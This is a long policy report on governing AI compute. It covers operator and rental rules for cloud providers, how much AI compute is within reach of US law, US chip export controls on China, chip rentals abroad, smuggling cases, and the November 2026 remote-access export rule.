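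The 6.13 million also leaves out some chips that run these developers' models. Microsoft uses its own compute to offer OpenAI's models to its customers, and that compute could be up to a quarter as large as OpenAI's fleet. Microsoft doesn't rent these chips to OpenAI, and its customers buy the models' answers rather than computing time. A rental rule would need to specify whether selling access to a ready-made model counts as renting compute. Heim and colleagues exclude such services from their definition of a compute provider.

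### Counting internal use as provision

In 2024, Heim and colleagues addressed the problem of self-supply by writing about "compute providers" instead of cloud providers, so that the term includes a company like Meta, which runs its data centres mainly for itself. Under their proposal, a company could not escape its duties by labelling its use as internal or by failing to list itself as a customer. In effect they favour an operator rule, with a threshold high enough to exclude everyone outside frontier AI.

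Some of the duties lose their purpose when the provider and the customer are the same company. Google, for example, does not need to check DeepMind's identity. It could still record how many chips DeepMind uses and estimate the size of its training runs, but the developer's own report would come from the same company, so Google could falsify both to understate a run. Heim and colleagues point out that the two sides of such an arrangement have unusually strong incentives to collude, because both profit from rapid progress.

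One proposal is to make a provider's access to advanced chips conditional on compliance, and possibly to use antitrust law to limit close partnerships such as Amazon's with Anthropic. A threat to withhold chips would work on Meta, which buys from Nvidia and AMD. Google designs most of its own AI chips, so a government would have to act against Broadcom or TSMC to make the same threat.

An operator rule thus covers twice as much compute as a rental rule, but it provides far less independent evidence about the added half. The rule would still be useful there, because a legal duty to keep records gives inspectors something to examine and employees something specific to report. But a government shouldn't treat Google's records on DeepMind as equivalent to Microsoft's records on OpenAI.

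### Smaller clouds and private clusters

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers used 38% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This assumes that chips take three months to install, which means the equivalent of about 16 million H100s were running. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were running and the five developers' share was about half.

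Hyperscalers still own much of the rest. Google and Meta use a lot of compute to choose which advertisements and posts people see, and cloud companies rent out chips to thousands of smaller customers. An operator rule would reach those data centres, though most of this work matters little to a regulator of frontier AI.

The harder cases are smaller clouds and organisations that buy chips for themselves. CoreWeave, the largest specialist cloud, has 850 megawatts of active capacity. At OpenAI's ratio of computation to power, this would be about 780,000 H100-equivalents, more than SpaceXAI used. Nebius, Nscale and Lambda are smaller, and there are dozens more. The five hyperscalers own 71% of all compute, but a law that applied only to them would leave a developer many other places to train a model. A threshold on each customer's use would avoid this, but even small providers would then have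 to track that use.

A rental rule would not apply to private clusters, because they have no customers. A pharmaceutical company or a well-funded startup could buy 32,500 H100s, enough to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation, and install them in its own building. An operator rule would apply, but the government would first have to know that the cluster existed, and an owner that wanted to avoid attention would not report it. The chip seller is more likely to know, since it or one of its distributors would have taken an order worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Sales records are therefore the best way to find out who operates private clusters.

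Governments outside the United States also support data centre projects, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI". Sales to these projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Companies seem to own most of these data centres, so this group overlaps with the smaller clouds. An American rule on cloud providers would not directly apply to a data centre that a foreign company runs for its own government.

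### How much compute is beyond the reach of US law?

Most AI compute is in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone there and about 10% to China, including chips made in China. Studies using other measures get similar results. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put about 75% of AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15% in China in March 2025. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) puts 67% of the electrical capacity of AI-oriented data centres in the United States in 2024 and projects 73% in 2030.

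That leaves about 18% of AI compute outside both countries. The operator's nationality matters there because a state can claim authority over its own companies' conduct abroad. The United States already lets its police demand data that American companies store in other countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, using public information. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total value. Among projects reported to involve AI, the American-operated share of the value was 56%.

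If American companies also operate 48% of the 18% of AI compute outside the US and China, US law could reach about another 9% of the world's total through them. With the 72% on American soil, that makes roughly 81%, leaving 10% in China and 9% elsewhere. This estimate is rough because the project data end in 2024 and include planned projects, investment is an imperfect substitute for computing capacity, and Richardson and colleagues could not identify the operator for 36% of the value. Some of those operators may be American, which would shrink the share US law can't reach.

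A government with legal authority over a cloud provider may still not control the provider's data centres abroad. If the US government ordered Microsoft to cut off a customer in Germany and a German court ordered it to continue the service, Microsoft would have to disobey one of them. Most large providers would probably try to avoid this by negotiating with both governments, which takes time.

Other governments have much less choice about where to start. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon are all American, so a country like France or Japan cannot regulate chip designers nearly as forcefully, but it can regulate the data centres on its territory. To find out which countries could do so, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, used the websites of six large cloud providers to list every "cloud region", a group of linked data centres in one area, as of October 2023. They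 found 101 regions that offered GPUs in 30 countries, with 27 of the regions in China and 22 in the United States.

They then looked at the type of chip. The United States, China and fifteen other countries had at least one region with the A100 or H100, the Nvidia chips best suited to training large models at the time. They call these fifteen the "Compute North" and suggest that these countries could require audits before a developer trains a model there. Thirteen more countries had only the older V100, which is better suited to running finished models. This "Compute South" could influence which AI systems operate locally but not how companies build them. The remaining countries had no regions with these chips, so they had nothing to regulate.

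The census counts cloud regions, not chips, so it cannot show how much compute a country has. It lists more regions in China than in the United States, but eight of the nine regions that offered the H100 were American and none were Chinese. It also leaves out TPUs and private clusters. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that an update by the same researchers, covering nine providers, counted 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, and that 24 of those countries had hardware for training. The United States had 26 of the regions, but The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* reports that American companies ran 87 of the 132, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6. A European government that regulates cloud providers will therefore often be regulating the local branch of Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

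### Would a strict cloud rule drive customers abroad?

Customers use cloud computing over a network, so they can switch to a provider in another country without moving equipment. Heim and colleagues warn that if one country acts alone, developers may go to places with weaker rules, and those with the riskiest projects would have the most reason to leave. Some governments might encourage this, much as Ireland has used low corporate taxes to attract multinational companies.

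Developers can move training to another country more easily than inference. Experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed said that developers in other countries could usually send training jobs to American data centres without losing much performance. The same should be true of American developers training abroad. Inference often has to run near its users, because delays make products such as voice assistants annoying to use. A rule on large training runs would therefore apply to the work that developers can most easily move abroad.

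The main obstacle to moving to foreign providers is finding enough chips. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. If 18% were outside the United States and China, and American companies operated 48% of those, other operators had at most about 1.9 million. OpenAI alone used 1.74 million. It could not move to foreign providers without taking nearly all of their capacity, much of which other customers had already reserved. Rental prices also rose about 30% in the first months of 2026 because compute was scarce.

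A smaller developer would have little trouble moving its training abroad. The 32,500 H100s needed for a 10^26-operation run in 90 days are less than 2% of that foreign capacity. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Chinese companies that already rent advanced chips in Southeast Asia and Japan, so long-distance rental works. A strict American cloud rule would probably still cover the largest developers, at least for several years, but miss some of those just above the threshold. These may include the developers a regulator most wants to watch, since a company planning something illegal has more reason to move than one that only wants to avoid paperwork.

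Heim and colleagues propose exporting advanced chips only to countries that enforce the same rules, a remedy Heim also raised in his 2023 interview. They call this a "club" and compare it to banking, where access to the American financial system depends partly on a country's controls on money laundering. A club could reduce American chip sales, and it works only while countries outside it have no good alternative supplier.

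### Developers with Chinese chips

Huawei is the most likely alternative chip supplier. Neither an American rule on cloud providers nor a rule on American chip makers covers a Huawei chip in a Chinese data centre. Only the Chinese government could regulate its use directly.

So far the gap is small compared with American production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that without access to foreign memory its output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. It also estimated that a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

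If Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, the Horinger site, with 7% as much compute, has something like 80,000. At 40% utilisation, these could perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks. There are too few Chinese chips to support a developer on the scale of OpenAI, but a single large site may have enough for a training run that American law would treat as significant.

China also has American chips that its companies bought before export controls tightened, bought legally afterwards, or obtained through smugglers. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of the country's compute, though the figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at about 2.8 million, based on how much Chinese companies would need. A separate count of supply gave nearly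 the same number, though ChinaTalk acknowledges that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

### When less compute is enough

All of these calculations assume that a dangerous model needs a large training run, which becomes less true each year as algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, a model that needs 32,500 H100s for 90 days today would need about 3,600 two years from now and 1,200 three years from now. At 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips, the power needed before cooling would fall from about 41 megawatts today to 1.5 in three years, and the cluster would fit in an ordinary commercial building.

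Heim and colleagues recommend constantly revising thresholds as this happens. They also give a reason to keep compute rules: new abilities are likely to appear first in the models that use the most compute. A rule on the largest runs would let officials see a new ability, and perhaps prepare for it, before smaller developers could reproduce it. The time they would have depends on how fast the algorithms improve.

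As the number of chips needed to train a given model falls, a rule on data centres is easier to adapt than a rule on chip sales, because regulators can apply a lower threshold to existing cloud customers but not to chips already sold. A company that bought 4,000 H100s when that was too few to cause concern would still own them two years later, when they could train a model that once took 32,500.

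A developer can also start from someone else's work. Ansari cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to stay under a training threshold. Besides using more compute for inference, a developer can fine-tune an existing smaller model, reuse parts of other models, or expand a model instead of training a large one from scratch. The last three methods move some of the computation into an earlier run, perhaps by another company, and a regulator that looks only at the latest customer would miss it. A law could count the compute from every stage, but a provider would not know how much went into a model its customer had downloaded.

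Regulating either cloud providers or chip makers would do least to reach people who adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The original developer may have trained the model on thousands of rented chips under full supervision, but once it publishes the weights, a user can adapt a small version on a few consumer graphics cards. That requires no cloud account and too few chips to meet any threshold for chip sales.

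## What happened when the United States controlled chips first?

In October 2022 the United States restricted the export of advanced AI chips to China. The rules took effect within weeks and made the best chips scarce and expensive there. Chinese developers then rented the same chips in other countries, mostly without breaking any law, while smugglers brought hundreds of thousands more into China. The US government tried several times to extend its rules to cloud services, but those attempts stalled or failed, and it had no binding rule on renting out the chips until November 2026.

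### Why chips were the easy place to start

US law already let BIS demand a licence before certain goods left the country, so the agency only had to add AI chips to its list to control them. It did so on 7 October 2022 for advanced chips going to China and computers containing them, and the chip controls took effect two weeks later. The same rule restricted parts for Chinese supercomputers, as well as equipment for making advanced chips.

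The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for public comments only after it had issued the rule. When it revised the rule a year later, it told companies that had wanted more warning that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking tools and stockpile supercomputer parts (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Some companies also complained that only a few specialists could understand the rule, and that other companies would refuse lawful sales out of caution. BIS disagreed that the rule was that hard to understand, but simplified it anyway.

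The agency had no such shortcut for cloud services, because it had said years earlier that they were not exports. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2009) answered a company that had asked how the export rules applied to cloud computing. An export means sending someone a product, software or technology, and a provider that lets a customer run calculations on its machines sends none of these, so the service fell outside the rules. If a foreign customer takes the results home, the provider is not the exporter, because the customer is the one who benefits. BIS concluded that providers did not have to ask their customers' nationality.

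The 2009 position of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made an exception for a provider that knows its service will directly help someone build missiles or chemical or biological weapons. A provider counts as knowing this if it is aware that it is highly probable. But the company had told BIS that it could not see what its customers were running, so the exception would rarely have applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) restated the 2009 position.

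How far chip controls can limit remote access depends on where the data centre is. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, explains that when American chips go to a data centre abroad, BIS can attach conditions to the export licence, including limits on who may use the chips remotely. Until November 2026 it had not done this. When Nvidia sells chips to a company in the United States, even a foreign company's subsidiary, nothing is exported, so there is no licence to attach conditions to. BIS could therefore have restricted remote use of a Malaysian data centre under its existing powers, but had few means of stopping a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia.

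### Redesigned chips and the 2023 rule

The 2022 rule applied to chips that had a total processing performance (TPP) above 4,800 and exchanged data with other chips at more than 600 gigabytes per second. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). It also exceeds the limit on data exchange.

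Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data at only 400 gigabytes per second. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded the limits on both calculation speed and data exchange, so Nvidia could sell the H800 to China. The slower data exchange would slow down large training runs, but buyers still got most of what they wanted.

The October 2023 rule, in force from 17 November, dropped the limit on data exchange. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence, and weaker chips could need one depending on their performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below the new limits of 2,400 and 3.2. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the United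 States required a licence for them in April 2025. The United States lifted that requirement in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

The 2023 rule also extended the controls to dozens of countries from which chips might reach China, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand were not among those countries. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, therefore could not buy H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company could buy them without a licence. BIS had not changed the rules on who could use the chips, so the Malaysian company could rent them to ByteDance.

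### Four attempts to regulate the cloud

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule that would have required US cloud providers, and foreign companies reselling their services, to verify the identity and ownership of foreign customers. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty came from Executive Order 14110. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) explains that the order was meant to show the government whether foreign organisations were training AI in American data centres. The identity checks came from an earlier order that President Trump signed in January 2021.

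The proposal did not become binding in the next two years. When Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, the reporting duty lost its legal basis, although the 2021 order stayed in force. In spring 2026, *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, still described providers as having no binding obligation to verify their customers. Even a final rule would have covered only American providers and their resellers, so an Indonesian company that bought Nvidia chips and rented them to a Chinese one would not have had to report the deal.

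California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, is the only one of the four attempts that would have applied to American customers. It would have applied to anyone operating a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, the same threshold as in Executive Order 14110. If a customer bought enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to identify the customer and its business purpose, assess whether the customer planned to train such a model, keep records and be able to shut down the customer's machines promptly. A covered model was one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train.

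Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected to the bill as a whole, mainly because it judged models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, which he said could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept duties for developers but dropped those for cluster operators. California therefore gave up the chance to check developers' figures independently against cloud providers' records.

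The Biden administration's last attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which tried to regulate the cloud through chip exports. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with broad exemptions for the United States' eighteen closest partners and a continued ban for China. Most other countries would each have had a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 TPP per chip. A quota like this would have limited the size of a rental business in Malaysia, whoever its customers were. Large cloud companies could have built beyond the quotas if they kept most of their capacity in the United States and partner countries.

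*The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, judged that this rule and a companion rule for foundries together closed most of the earlier loopholes. But on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and would rescind it. On the same day BIS warned that providing chips to train a model for a Chinese company could require a licence if the provider knew that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning slightly broadened the 2009 exception, but a provider that did not ask what a model was for still faced little legal risk.

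Congress tried to change the definition of an export through the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled chips as it regulates shipments, with licences and penalties. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Two Republicans and two Democrats sponsored a Senate version, but it had not passed by November. An earlier version stalled in the Senate in 2024. Neither the current bill nor the earlier one would have restricted anyone directly, since BIS would still have had to write rules using its new power.

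Crowell & Moring, a law firm, notes that cloud companies had based their compliance systems on the 2009 opinion for nearly twenty years, which helps explain the industry's opposition. Tan suggests that the government may also have had reasons to leave the gap open. US surveillance law allows the intelligence agencies to collect information about foreigners from American cloud companies, so a Chinese developer renting in the United States may reveal something about its work. Cutting off rentals is also a threat the government can carry out only once. Doing so early for a small gain would leave it with less to bargain with later. China could also retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it restricted exports of rare earths.

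The idea survived in other legislation. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the AI Overwatch Act would permanently ban both the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. Congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the act to the annual defence bill.

### Renting within the law

Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips through Amazon Web Services. Reuters found this in 2024 in Chinese procurement documents, which recorded a payment of about 200,000 yuan, or $28,000. At the $1.34 an hour that Epoch AI uses for later rentals, that would rent 800 H100s for a little over a day, which is too little to train a frontier model. But the university could legally rent chips that it could not legally buy, and Amazon had no duty to tell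 anyone.

INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, operated on a larger scale. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that it was using around 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. Tan argues that this is enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too little to train a new one, which understates what the chips can do. Epoch AI's figures imply that a Blackwell chip equals about 2.5 H100s, so INF Tech had the equivalent of about 5,800 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they could perform about 1.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. That is more than the 10^25 threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk and about a sixth of the 10^26 threshold in the revoked American order.

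The Chinese technology company Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips. These have about as much computing power as 37,500 H100s, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. Buying the B200s for use in China would have required a licence, which BIS would almost certainly have refused. Alibaba and ByteDance have also used chips in South-East Asia to train their latest language models, according to Tan.

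None of these rentals legally counted as evasion. Restricting them would have required a rule on chip use, and a know-your-customer rule for American providers would have covered Shenzhen University's case but not INF Tech's or Tencent's.

### Rentals in dispute

On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 processors and had accessed similar hardware in Thailand, potentially to train its models. Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, reported that the company had not publicly responded.

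The allegation combines two things that the law treated differently. If Moonshot had the servers in China, someone had probably broken export rules to get them there. Using a Thai company's servers over the internet was generally lawful in July 2026, provided the company had obtained them legally. Kratsios gave no quantities or dates that would help an outsider judge either claim.

The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts* reports that Bloomberg later found filings showing Moonshot had signed contracts in August to rent 32 Supermicro servers with B300 chips, another Blackwell model. The contracts valued each server at 13.5 million yuan (about $2 million), roughly 350% above the US price. That premium suggests the servers were already in China, because it would be odd in Thailand, where Nvidia's partners could sell them legally at the time. But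 the price alone does not prove this. The deal was also small, since 32 servers with eight chips each equal only about 640 H100s. Moonshot was also in talks to rent at least 8,000 GPUs in Europe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, lawfully rented computing power in South-East Asia to Chinese companies, but US authorities suspect that it also diverted chips to China. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarises a *New York Times* investigation from October 2025. Megaspeed began in 2023 as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company, and soon committed to buying $2 billion of Nvidia hardware in a year. It has said it conducts lawful business and complies with US export controls.

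Server makers supplying Nvidia systems had to show that their customers had three years of company records and were not majority-owned by Chinese nationals. According to NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*, which relays a *Financial Times* investigation, a group of Chinese companies planned to buy an existing offshore company and present it as a cloud provider. A Hong Kong resident then acquired 7Road's Singapore unit and renamed it Megaspeed. Someone who can buy an old company can easily pass a check on company age and ownership.

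Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at its sites, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI cites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but the count doesn't show where they went. Indonesian police who raided a Megaspeed subsidiary in 2026 found rows of server racks without GPUs.

The investigation was slow. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, the Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list in June. But large shipments to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, continued for another eight months, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.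 Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given it permission to supply Megaspeed.

BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List only on 23 November 2026. The order cited a "significant risk" of diversion, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. BIS will generally refuse licences to supply the seven companies. One of them is Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that had lent money to Speedmatrix. Alibaba says the listing is a mistake because Apex never diverted chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

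Both chip rules were in force before most of Megaspeed's purchases, and the company kept its access to new chips for many months after the government became suspicious. Under a cloud rule, officials would have learned which Chinese companies were renting from Megaspeed, but they would have found the missing chips only if they had also compared the capacity it rented out with the capacity it had bought.

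### Smuggling

In the largest known criminal case, US prosecutors accuse several Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company, which passed them on through brokers. In the indictment, they specifically allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion would have bought about 80,000 chips, but says possibly only half of them went to China. The courts have not yet tested most of these claims.

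Taiwan's case is much smaller. On 24 August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung charged a group that included a senior Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees. The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe* reports that the group allegedly shipped 74 servers with B300 chips to China through Japan and Indonesia. Authorities seized another 56 servers before they could be shipped. At eight chips a server, the shipments come to about 600 chips. The Business Times reports nine defendants, while Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports eight. Taiwan has not accused Nvidia or Supermicro of wrongdoing.

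This case shows a different problem from Megaspeed's because the alleged smugglers worked for the companies that the rule depends on. A sales manager may know which customer records an inspector will check. On-site inspections may not prevent smuggling either. In an earlier case, a broker calling himself William arranged a $120 million order for 2,400 chips. The order was large enough to require an inspection by Nvidia staff, but Epoch AI still counts those chips as diverted.

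| Case | Rough size in H100-equivalents | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 5,800 | Lawful rental |
| Tencent, Japan | 37,500 | Lawful rental |
| Moonshot's August contracts | 640 | Disputed |
| Megaspeed's missing chips | 111,000 | Under investigation |
| Supermicro, United States | 141,000 | Charges, not yet proven |
| Taiwan group | 1,500 | Charges, not yet proven |

The smuggling cases look much larger than the rentals, but this may only be because prosecutors and customs officers looked for smuggled chips, while rentals, being legal, left few public records. Trade statistics are another sign of how much smuggling the known cases miss. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

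### Did the controls slow China down?

Chips in China became more expensive. In one smuggling case in Epoch AI's database, about 2,000 chips worth $50 million at the manufacturers' prices sold for $103 million. William's buyer paid $50,000 a chip, well above the normal price of an H100. Higher prices encouraged more smuggling. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled chips tripled between 2024 and 2025, to 480,000 H100-equivalents, partly because the United States cut off the H20 for a few months. Renting abroad avoided most of this premium, so the companies that paid it were mainly those that needed chips inside China.

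Supporters of the controls reply that without them, China would have bought the chips directly and in far larger numbers. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts Nvidia's share of China's AI compute market before the controls at 90%, so Chinese companies would probably have kept buying from it. The best evidence of how much they would have bought comes from 2026, after the Trump administration decided to allow sales of the H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's best. BIS issued the rule in January, and the government would take a quarter of the revenue through a tariff, according to CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026).

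Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. That is more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that a million H200s would raise the AI compute installed in China in 2026 by 250% compared with using only Chinese chips. An open market would therefore have given Chinese developers much more compute than smuggling did.

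But none of the approved chips had shipped by May. China blocked H200 imports at the border to protect its own chip industry, and Nvidia later stopped the shipments. So ending the American ban in 2026 was not enough to get the chips into China. It would probably have been enough in 2022, when Chinese companies had few alternatives and their government was less determined to make them buy domestic chips. Supporters and critics of the controls mainly disagree about how much of that change the controls caused.

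Critics say the controls created Nvidia's Chinese competitors. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the controls with a 1998 law he voted for, which treated American satellites as weapons and led foreign manufacturers to develop satellites without American parts. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Nvidia told Semafor much the same in *The biggest fear in the AI race* (Albergotti, 2025).

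Counting chips overstates Huawei's progress. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Even if all 572,000 were Huawei's best model, they would have only as much computing power as 70,000 to 115,000 of Nvidia's leading chips. He cites an estimate that Huawei will produce about 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

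Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Semafor that Huawei's chips are "lousy" because of export controls. His example is the ban on TSMC making advanced chips for Huawei, not the ban on selling Nvidia's chips to China. Restricting foundries and chipmaking equipment limits what Huawei can produce, while restricting Nvidia's sales gives Huawei more customers. Huawei's weakness is therefore good evidence for the manufacturing restrictions, but little evidence of whether the sales ban was worth it.

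The success of the sales ban depends partly on how much compute Chinese companies rented instead, and nobody has a good figure for that. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025 were available to rent commercially. If Chinese customers had rented a tenth of those 9 million, they would have had about a third more compute than the 2.8 million H100-equivalents ChinaTalk estimates China had. ChinaTalk argues that the United States cannot know how China uses American compute without some kind of customer check.

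If the sales ban had only moved Chinese demand from buying chips to renting them, the United States would still have had more control than under free sales, because a data centre's owner can cut off a customer, while chips in Shenzhen are beyond US control. Chinese developers could have trained the same models until their access was cut off.

That control weakened as the government waited to use it. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of South-East Asia's new capacity in contracts of five to seven years. A contract signed in 2025 would run until at least 2030, so any restriction imposed in the meantime would have to exempt it or force a Malaysian or Indonesian company to break a contract that was legal when signed.

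## How does the November 2026 rule use chip exports to regulate cloud services?

Since 19 November 2026, a company that exports advanced AI chips has needed a US licence if it knows they are going to a foreign data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The data centre's operator can also need a licence, even if it had no part in the export and none of its chips have moved. With this rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", BIS uses its power over exported goods to control a service that it had said for years was not an export.

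The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule as an interim final rule, so it took effect while the agency was still collecting comments. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies don't usually describe their own rules this way, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes the wording as a sign that officials disagreed about whether to issue the rule. The rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive following scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

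The official text calls AI "super intelligence", a term the government adopted after an executive order in September, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). But the rule is about ordinary AI chips and models.

### When a seller needs a licence

The core of the rule is a new section of the export regulations, section 744.24. Under it, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer covered items if it has "knowledge" that they are destined for a data centre that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power.

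The rule covers advanced AI chips, the servers and computers that contain them, and related software and technology. This section does not cover memory chips sold separately. Export rules often exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this exemption does not apply here if a company knows about the restricted use. A server assembled in Taiwan around Nvidia chips is therefore covered.

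The data centre can be in any country except the United States. Sites count together if they are "linked", meaning a physical or digital network lets them share work and copy data as a single system. An operator that gave a Chinese customer 500 H100s in Johor and 500 in Singapore, pooled over a network, would have to count all 1,000.

Restricted companies are headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A subsidiary elsewhere, such as Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex, is also restricted if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

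The limit applies to computing power provided "to or for" these companies, so it also covers some customers that are not restricted themselves. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that a customer's use counts if the customer is training a model for a restricted company, helping to train one, or supplying one to it. If a Singapore software firm rented 1,000 H100s to build a model for a bank in Shanghai, the data centre would be over the limit even with no Chinese customers. The supply category is very broad, since a Japanese company that runs a model on rented chips and sells access to it might have a few Chinese business clients among thousands. The data centre's operator would need to know about its customers' customers, and its existing contracts may not give it the right to ask.

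### Why a seller cannot avoid asking

Export law already defined "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true. But as long as BIS did not treat renting out chips as an export, sellers and cloud providers had little reason to find out who was using the chips. Under the new rule, they take a risk if they don't find out.

To show that it did not know about a restricted use, a seller must obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. The checks must establish whether restricted companies directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. If the data centre declines or is unable to provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knows about a restricted use unless the seller resolves the problem before shipping. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) summarises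 this as a requirement to know the customer's customer.

Suppose a server builder receives an order for 2,000 H100s from an operator in Japan. The builder asks how the operator identifies its customers, and the operator produces ownership records showing that Chinese companies rent 500 of its existing H100s. Those chips total about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the limit. If the operator also has no plans to rent more to such companies, the builder can ship without a licence under this section. If the operator refuses to answer, the builder has to assume that a licence is required and apply for one.

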